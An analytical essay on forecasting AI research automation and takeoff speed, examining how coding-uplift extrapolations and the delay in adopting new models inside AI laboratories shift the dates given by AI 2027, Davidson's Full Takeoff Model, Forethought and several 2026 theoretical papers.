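| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
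| A toy model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three ignore any further speedup from automation. The last includes it, and in its median run AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because progress must then grow less steeply than in most runs that reach 1.7. Even so, a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the part of the speedup above 1 doubled every 3.3 months.

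In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that forecasters should have believed what the companies were saying months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He also points out that when people extrapolate an exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates produce large differences in dates. The table shows this, with dates that span well over a year although most start from the same few measurements.

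### Extrapolating coding uplift

The change of method came three months before, in August, with the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Until then the project had used METR's time horizons to work out when an automated coder would arrive. It now prefers to estimate how much AI already speeds up engineers and extend that. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If today's uplift is U₀, the automated coder needs an uplift of U*, and the remainder doubles every d months, the wait is

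T = d · log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The requirement matters much less here than it did with time horizons, where the values Kokotajlo thought possible were ten doublings apart. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 40 adds one doubling, or five months, to the wait. The other two inputs matter more, as changing one input at a time shows.

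| Change to Kokotajlo's median case | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4, as in Anthropic's survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, the low figure from METR's second trial | 44 months | April 2030 |

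Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because of that trial's selection problem. He settled on 2 by weighing 1.04 against the Anthropic survey and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 for all research labour, since the uplift in coding alone is presumably higher.

The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters therefore replaced the model's release date with the date when the trend would have reached the model's score. This lengthens the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is five months because he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt,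 who both have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

The AI Futures Project grants that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. That is right if staff exaggerate the part of the speedup above 1 by the same proportion each time. A bigger weakness is that the first figure was so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the result a lot. The corrected doubling time would be 4.8 months if the true figure were 1.5 instead of 1.25, and 2.6 months if it were 1.1. The two figures also differ in kind, since the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

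In the full AI Futures Model, three things determine how AI takes over coding: today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of capability at which AI can do them all. The old method derived that level from time horizons, while the new one derives it from how fast uplift is growing today. Uplift then grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as the automated coder gets closer, which is one reason Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier than May 2028. The authors' August forecasts for the automated coder, after their personal adjustments, were as follows.

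| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. All three medians were for an AI that can replace a company's coders. In November the same people expected an AI that can replace a company's researchers, which is harder, by the end of 2027.

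### Where the adoption delay goes

An uplift trend already includes a steady adoption delay, because uplift measures AI in use. In Kokotajlo's median case, engineers would actually be working 20 times as fast in May 2028. If the laboratory takes six months to get the full benefit of a new model, the AI that makes this possible would exist by November 2027, the date a forecast from benchmark scores would give.

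Any change in the delay moves the date by the same amount. If the delay has fallen from six months to one by the time the automated coder is due, the date moves from May 2028 to the end of 2027. If it has instead grown to a year, the date becomes November 2028. The delay could grow if new models arrive faster than teams can learn to use them, or if the company starts to review more of what its AIs do.

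Changes in the lag during the measurement period distort the forecast more, because the forecaster extends them into the future. If the lag fell from five months to two between surveys taken seven months apart, the second survey would reflect ten more months of AI progress than the first. A doubling time that looked like 3.5 months would really be five, and in Kokotajlo's median case the forecast would be more than six months too early. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where many engineers were learning to work with AI agents for the first time. But when Mythos Preview came out in April, staff had had access to it for at most six weeks, so the later survey may have missed gains that came with practice.

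The full model handles the delay less well than the simple extrapolation, because it matches today's uplift to today's AI. In August the model had ECI scores rising by 15 points a year. If a laboratory is six months behind in adopting AI, its present uplift comes from AI that was 7.5 points weaker, so the model sets the requirement for an automated coder 7.5 points too high. At the present pace, gaining those points takes six months, and the model's date for the speedup is right. But if AI doubles the pace of progress, gaining them takes three months, which amounts to assuming that people also adopt AI twice as fast. If adoption still takes six months, the model's date is three months too early.

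Some indirect evidence suggests that the gap between benchmarks and real work has been fairly steady. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's tests, and the gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. If horizons double every four and a half months, real tasks trail the tests by about four and a half to seven months. This lag reflects only what AI can do, while an uplift trend also reflects how quickly staff adopt it. The gap also varies by type of work. On software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, Redwood Research puts the horizon at about 20 times METR's, compared with the four times it had expected.

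Halstead sees another way the trend could mislead. Engineers already gain less from AI than they might because they can't fully trust its judgement or its motives, and the measured uplift reflects this. If AI's trustworthiness improves more slowly than its technical skill, this lack of trust will hold engineers back more and more, and uplift will fall below the trend. A longer delay would look much the same in the data.

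Since August the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption doesn't quite fit the new method, because the surveys record the actual lag at a real company, including any time its staff lost through habit or caution. The assumption excludes future government intervention and deliberate pauses from the forecast, but it can't remove delays already in the data.

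### Revenue and time horizons

The project kept time horizons as a second way of estimating when the automated coder will arrive and added the revenue of the leading AI company as a third. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder. If the ECI rose 15 points a year, revenue would keep growing tenfold annually, as Anthropic's has for several years. They expect a slowdown, so their median estimates of the current growth rate are five- to sevenfold a year.

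Revenue also measures AI in use, but mostly use by customers. It depends on how long banks and law firms take to buy AI, which is weak evidence of how long an AI company takes to use its own. Revenue also rises when a company raises its margins or moves chips from research to serving customers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects and from computing deals that suppliers finance, so revenue could keep rising without better AI. Another thought that competition between similar models could hold revenue down however capable the models become.

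Each author chose weights for the three methods, and uplift got the most weight. They have a clearer idea of the uplift an automated coder needs than of the revenue or time horizon, and they expect uplift to grow closer to exponentially than time horizons as effective compute increases. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability of the three.

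All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. But the same person had guessed all the inputs, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously favoured the dates they already believed. Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift figures. The methods also share a forecast of how fast capability will grow, so an error in that forecast would shift all three dates together. In November the forecasters decided that capability was growing much faster than they had thought.

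### Training runs and a minimum length for takeoff

The August update also added a delay to the model. Until then, a better algorithm raised effective compute at once, as if the company's existing AI had been trained with it. The model now simulates the leading AI's training run, so an algorithm helps only as the company trains with it. The team made this change for Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI development, because it also wanted to estimate the effect of limits on computing power.

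The AI Futures Project describes the result as a somewhat slower takeoff, with less chance of a very fast one. A simplified case shows why the effect is largest for fast takeoffs. Suppose a company trains a model for three months on a fixed number of chips and switches to each new algorithm immediately. If software efficiency doubles once a year, the finished model has 92% of the effective compute it would have had if the whole run had used the algorithm available at the end. If efficiency doubles every month, it has 42%, and if it doubles every two weeks, 24%. In all three cases the model is only a month to a month and a half behind the newest software, but software efficiency doubles twice in that time at the fastest pace.

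This is a retraining lag of the kind Forethought examined. The model still leaves out the time people need to put a better AI to work. The omission of training time made Halstead suspect that the model lacked other sequential steps too, since real AI research has many more stages than the equations do. To allow for such steps, Halstead gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff of six months, counted from the automated coder to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything.

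The adjustment is small. If 20% of the simulations had takeoffs of under six months before it, 15% would after it. A two-month takeoff becomes one month longer on average, and a seven-month takeoff doesn't change. An adoption lag would lengthen every takeoff, because a company would need just as long to adopt its AI in a slow takeoff. Halstead also added a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. This second adjustment shortens a 12-year takeoff by two to ten years in three simulations out of four.

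### Checking AI 2027 against events

The forecasters also use *AI 2027* to make new forecasts by comparing its numbers with what has happened, calculating the pace of events relative to the scenario, and stretching the rest of its timeline to match. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. They raised their figure to about 75% in July, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo estimates that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

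Those averages concealed a large difference between capability and speedup. Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that, in the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. In August the forecasters judged that the real speedup was much further behind schedule than the other measures. Part of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. The rest is consistent with laboratories being slow to benefit from their AI, but bottlenecks could also explain it.

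Lifland and colleagues read the METR report as showing that, by November, the speedup had gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. Some of that change must come from better measurement, because the surveys and trials available in August were already several months old. A forecaster who treats a four-month-old estimate of uplift as current will predict the automated coder four months too late. Better models probably explain much of the rest. Anthropic's researchers may also have been learning to use capabilities their models already had. That would stop increasing the speed of research once they had caught up, so to the extent that it explains the jump, dates extrapolated from the second half of 2026 will be too early.

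## The same delays put into each forecast: months against years

None of the forecasters has published how their dates would change if an AI company took three months, a year, or two years to put each new model to work in its own research. The same delay affects some forecasts much more than others, because they start from different measures of capability and apply the delay at different points.

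| Forecast | Measure of capability | Conversion to research speed | Where the delay is | Published effect on the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute | Formula based on the share of research tasks AI can do | Up to a year inside the word "readily"; none in the simulation | Takeoff about 30% longer, by eye |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Effective compute | None; research speed depends on money | Absent | None |
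| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Milestones | A guessed multiplier for each milestone | Absent | None |
| Forethought's models | AI that can do all AI research | One estimated starting speedup, then a feedback loop | Adoption comes before the start; one model includes retraining | Retraining makes an explosion two or three times as long |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | No single measure | No equation | Decades for the economy; no figure for laboratories | None |
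| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Effective compute, estimated from time horizons | Equations for coding, experiments and research taste | Absent | None |
| AI Futures Project, August to November 2026 | Measured coding uplift and research speed | Extrapolation, and the same equations | Inside the measurements, plus training time | Training time makes takeoff somewhat slower |

Davidson tested how much the other inputs matter by moving each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the rest fixed. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff, followed by the effective FLOP gap. Adoption lag is not in this ranking because the simulation has no such input.

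The simple calculations below use the published inputs to give an idea of what is missing. They are illustrations, not results from the forecasters' own simulations.

### A lag at each of AI 2027's milestones

While a company adopts a new AI, it still has the old one. Suppose the next milestone is H years of human-only research away. For a lag of L years the company works at the old multiplier, m₀, and completes m₀L years' worth of research. It does the rest at the new multiplier, m₁. The total time is

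T = L + (H − m₀L)/m₁ = H/m₁ + L(1 − m₀/m₁)

If the company finishes the work before the lag ends, the new AI doesn't help and the step takes its maximum time, T = H/m₀.

In *AI 2027*, the three gaps after the superhuman coder would take 4, 19 and 95 years of human-only research, and the multipliers at the start of each gap are 5, 25 and 250. The calculation also needs a multiplier for the AI the company uses before the coder. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts, that multiplier is nearly 5 by the time the coder arrives, but only because every earlier AI also went into use immediately. A multiplier of 2 seems more reasonable for a company that adopts its AIs late.

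| Lag at each milestone | Coder to superhuman researcher | To superintelligent researcher | To artificial superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 years | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 4.2 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.18 | 6.5 |

With a two-year lag, the company reaches the superhuman researcher on the day it starts using the superhuman coder, so the coder has contributed nothing to the researcher's development. With any longer lag, the company reaches the researcher before it starts using the coder.

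Changing the assumed starting multiplier of 2 makes little difference. With a one-year lag, a multiplier of 1.5 adds about a month to the total, and a multiplier of 3 shortens it by two to three months.

Very long lags have less effect than one might expect, because the company eventually benefits from its older AIs. If it put every AI to use ten years late, takeoff would last about 15.5 years. The decades of delay that Kapoor and Narayanan describe in the economy would therefore slow *AI 2027*'s takeoff but not prevent it, even if they also applied inside the AI lab.

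The total without a lag is 1.9 years. *AI 2027*'s result is shorter, about one year, because Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise within each gap. To add a lag of L years to their version, one can make the multiplier depend on how far the company had got L years earlier, and keep it at 2 until the coder is in use. The total is then 0.9 years with no lag, 1.9 with a lag of three months, 3.7 with one year and 5.5 with two.

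A three-month lag adds a year to the gradual version, compared with seven months in the version with steps. In the gradual version, each of the many small improvements reaches the researchers three months late. During the last stretch before superintelligence, the multiplier's doubling time falls from about six weeks to less than a week. By then, a company that is three months behind is working with an AI from a much earlier stage of takeoff.

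These delays are large even compared with the published uncertainty about the first step, from the coder to the superhuman researcher. In nine out of ten of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations, that step takes less than 0.95 years. With a one-year lag, the gradual version takes 1.35 years, slower than nearly all the simulations. The uncertainty about the whole takeoff is far wider, since their 80% interval for artificial superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A lag of a year or two hardly matters at the late end of that interval but matters a great deal at the early end, because June 2027 is only three months after the coder arrives. A company that needed three months to adopt the coder would have done six months' worth of research by then.

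If the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, the lag adds no time to the first gap, but the company still has to adopt the AI before it can speed up the next step.

### The same lags in slower forecasts

Davidson's best-guess takeoff lasts about five years with AI's help and 12 without it. This can be reproduced with a simple model in which AI's help multiplies the pace of progress by a factor that grows exponentially with progress, from 1 at the start of takeoff to about 8 at the end. The last row of the next table shows the result when this factor depends on the AI of L years earlier.

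| Length of takeoff | No lag | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, multiplier changes at milestones | 1.9 years | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| *AI 2027*, multiplier rises gradually | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Full Takeoff Model, best guess | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

A one-year lag makes Davidson's best-guess takeoff 30% longer, which matches the correction made by eye. That correction also has to cover other delays, so it is slightly too small if laboratories need a year. In the gradual version of *AI 2027*, a lag of only two or three weeks would lengthen takeoff by 30%, so no single percentage can correct both forecasts.

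Adding a lag also makes the two forecasts more alike. Without a lag, Davidson's takeoff takes nearly six times as long as *AI 2027*'s. With a one-year lag it takes less than twice as long, and with a two-year lag about 1.4 times as long. The comparison is loose because the forecasts measure takeoff between different milestones. But much of their disagreement is about how fast research goes once a laboratory has fully adopted the AI. That matters less if adoption takes a year, because the time a laboratory needs to change how it works then makes up a larger part of both forecasts.

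Forethought's simulation starts with a fully automated researcher already in use, so an adoption lag affects only its successors. In a typical run, with computing power fixed, a three-month lag cuts the first year's progress from four years' worth to two. With a one-year lag, the company uses its original AI for the whole first year, uses up the easy improvements, and makes only about 1.2 years' worth of progress. It makes 0.9 years' worth in the second year, when its first improved AIs come into use.

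With a two-year lag, the first year is the same, but the second brings only about 0.4 years' worth of progress. The company would then progress more slowly than AI companies have in recent years, when growing computing power supplied half of the progress. A software intelligence explosion would look like a short burst of progress, then a slump until the next AI was ready. In practice, the company would probably keep buying chips, so the slump would be milder.

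### What a lag implies about AI that already exists

The AI Futures Project's forecast from August 2026 extrapolates from measured uplift, which already includes any steady delay. Adding a lag to its dates would therefore count the delay twice. If there is a lag, the AI behind each speedup exists earlier than it would without one.

The newest AI could therefore be more useful than the measurements suggest. Latent uplift is how much faster engineers would work with the newest AI once they had fully adopted it. If measured uplift is U and the part above 1 doubles every d months, a steady lag of L months implies a latent uplift of

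1 + (U − 1) · 2^(L/d)

The next table uses Kokotajlo's August medians: an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20.

| Lag | Latent uplift in August 2026 | When the automated coder exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | May 2028 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | February 2028 |
| 1 year | 6.3 | May 2027 |
| 2 years | 29 | May 2026 |

If laboratories took two years to adopt AI, and nothing else held engineers back, they would have had an automated coder since May 2026 without knowing how to use it, which is hard to believe. The engineers' twofold speedup in August 2026 would also have had to come from the AIs of August 2024. Those AIs were older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that slowed down METR's experienced developers, so two years of practice would have had to turn a slowdown into a doubling of speed. The amount of code merged at Anthropic rose within about a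 quarter of each new model, which also suggests a much shorter lag.

The argument depends on the trend in uplift and the threshold for an automated coder. If the required uplift were 32, which is the AI Futures Model's median, a latent uplift of 29 would fall just short. If the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every eight months instead of five, a two-year lag would imply a latent uplift of only 9. But if it doubled every three and a half months, even a 15-month lag would imply that an automated coder already existed.

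A one-year lag is harder to rule out. It would mean that engineers could already have been working about six times as fast in August if they had known how to use their newest models. Some of that unused speedup might be real, but the tests of AI on research and on Epoch AI's own tasks suggest that the models also lack abilities that more practice with them would probably not supply.

The jump in November makes a long lag even less plausible. If the speedup of 1.7 came with a three-month lag, and the part of the speedup above 1 kept doubling every 3.3 months, the newest AIs could already make progress 2.3 times as fast. With a one-year lag, the figure would be almost ten times, which would be surprising for models that did not yet meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A delay of a few months fits the evidence better, unless the recent growth came largely from staff catching up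 with older models.

### Models with an explicit delay

Three theoretical papers from 2026 build a delay directly into the feedback between AI and AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines this delay, τ, as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, including training, testing and adoption. The pace of progress at time t then depends on how capable AI was at time t − τ.

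Burtsev compares two forces. A more capable AI makes research more productive, but each advance also makes the next one harder. The ratio of the first effect to the second is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much productivity an improvement could add, χ is the share of this gain that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones later, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. If R is below 1, its effect dies away.

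The delay does not appear in this ratio, so an organisation that takes two years to adopt its AI can have self-amplifying progress, as can one that takes two weeks. Progress amplifies more slowly with the longer delay, because an extra improvement can grow at most R-fold during each delay, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.5, the improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months with a half-year delay, or every year with a one-year delay. This fits the distinction between a bottleneck and a lag. Progress still amplifies if people use everything the AI produces a year late, but it may stop amplifying altogether if they discard half of it because it fails their tests, since that lowers χ.

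Burtsev's reference scenarios use a delay of half a year. In one with very strong feedback, AI goes from matching people on a broad set of tasks to far surpassing them in 0.45 years. Because this is shorter than the delay, the AI that reaches the first threshold can't help reach the second, and the whole acceleration comes from weaker AIs that were already in use. The same happens in the first step of *AI 2027* if adoption takes two years.

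Burtsev never changes the delay alone, so these scenarios can't show how much it matters. Three further scenarios use delays of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 year, but they also differ in research effort and in how freely organisations share their advances. The one with the longest delay reaches the first threshold soonest, after nine years, partly because its research effort is greater. Burtsev presents all these scenarios as demonstrations of mechanisms rather than forecasts.

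Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, isolate the delay more clearly. They start from the equation that Forethought and others use for a software intelligence explosion, and let research depend on the AI that existed D months ago:

growth of A per month = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t − D)]^λ

A is the quality of the software, k converts it into research labour, and c sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. Without a delay, and with illustrative values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, software that at first doubles about every four and a half months reaches infinite A after about 17 months. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, keeps A finite at every date, even when improvements arrive at random times.

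Growth can still be extremely fast with a delay. If the delay is three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months, so if software improved tenfold over some period, it would be a hundredfold better six months later and ten thousandfold better six months after that. Solving their equation gives the time needed for a thousandfold improvement as about 16 months without a delay, 33 months with a three-month delay, more than five years with a one-year delay, and nearly eight years with a two-year delay. The three-month delay roughly doubles the time, as it does in the gradual version of *AI 2027*.

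The proof assumes that all of AI's help arrives late, and Li and colleagues point out that it does not cover systems that also have instant feedback. A real laboratory would have both kinds, since some improvements, such as better prompts, need no retraining. How much the instant feedback helps depends on how far the laboratory can get with quick improvements before it needs a new model.

A lag can also affect estimates of how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish research that AI could automate from research that companies have automated, which may lag because of slow adoption or regulation. They calculate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power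 or staff. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the productivity gains that engineers report, and think it has been rising.

Engineers can report only the uplift from AI they have learned to use. If they are six months behind and the index rises by 15 points a year, the 9% figure describes AI about seven points weaker than the newest. Because reported uplift has been rising, the uplift from the newest AI may already be closer to 15%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and its other uncertainties are probably larger. But anyone using reported uplift to tell when the threshold has been crossed would find out late, by however long engineers take to learn to use new AI.

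### Fixed, shrinking and one-off lags

A fixed lag lengthens the later steps of takeoff by a larger percentage. In the table of *AI 2027*'s milestones, a three-month lag lengthens the first step by 19%, the second by 26% and the third by 59%. This is partly because the later steps are shorter to begin with, and partly because the new AI is a larger improvement on the old one, so the company loses more by working without it. The company works at two fifths of the speed it could have reached during the first lag, and at one tenth of that speed during the third.

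The simpler model in METR (2026), which uses Amdahl's law, has the same property. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the speedup from 5x to 10x, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it again to 20x. Early on, being five percentage points behind barely slows a laboratory, but a laboratory at 90% that would otherwise be at 95% works at half the possible speed.

Davidson expects AI to far surpass professionals within a year of matching them at every cognitive task, with the first doubling of software taking a month or less. A laboratory with a three-month lag would soon be about three doublings behind. With a one-year lag, it would have to get from matching professionals to far surpassing them using the AIs it had adopted before AI reached the professionals' level.

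All this assumes that the lag stays the same length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if it gets shorter. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and treats progress as a series of steps, each of which has to finish before the next AI can help. Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the steps shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. How much each step improves the AI matters surprisingly little, as long as the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

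Steps that keep getting shorter can still add up to an unlimited amount of time. If the nth step takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the first hundred steps take more than five years, and the total keeps growing without limit as more steps are added.

Ord thinks the steps will eventually stop getting shorter. A company can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training it takes months to try, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones keep up. If each step improves the AI by a fixed proportion, growth accelerates while the steps get shorter, then becomes a fast but steady exponential once they stop shortening.

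Forecasts covering a few years depend more on the first few lags than on the ultimate limit. The next table uses *AI 2027*'s milestones again, with multipliers that change in steps. It compares three companies that take equally long to adopt the superhuman coder. The first takes just as long to adopt each later AI. The second adopts each later AI in half the time it needed for the one before, perhaps because AI helps with the work. The third has a lag only for the coder, because what it builds then also works for every later AI.

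| Lag for the superhuman coder | Same lag each time | Half as long each time | Only one lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

If the delay at the first milestone is three months, the three companies finish within five months of each other, but if it is two years, they finish more than three years apart. A forecaster who expects a short delay can therefore largely ignore whether it will shrink, while one who expects a delay of years also needs to consider whether it will.

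For the technical work, a real laboratory would probably fall somewhere between a lag that halves each time and one that happens only once. Tests, security arrangements and connections to the company's code can mostly stay in place when a new model arrives, and a superhuman coder could rebuild whatever has to change. But the superhuman researcher would also decide what the company should work on, whereas the coder only takes over work whose results people can check. Managers may want to watch the researcher's decisions for months before following them, however well they had adapted to the coder. Their lag could then be longer at the second milestone, where a year of delay adds 0.8 years to takeoff instead of 0.6.

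Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Laboratories could also report when each model finished training and when their researchers came to rely on it. After a few models, forecasters could see whether the adoption lag was shrinking.
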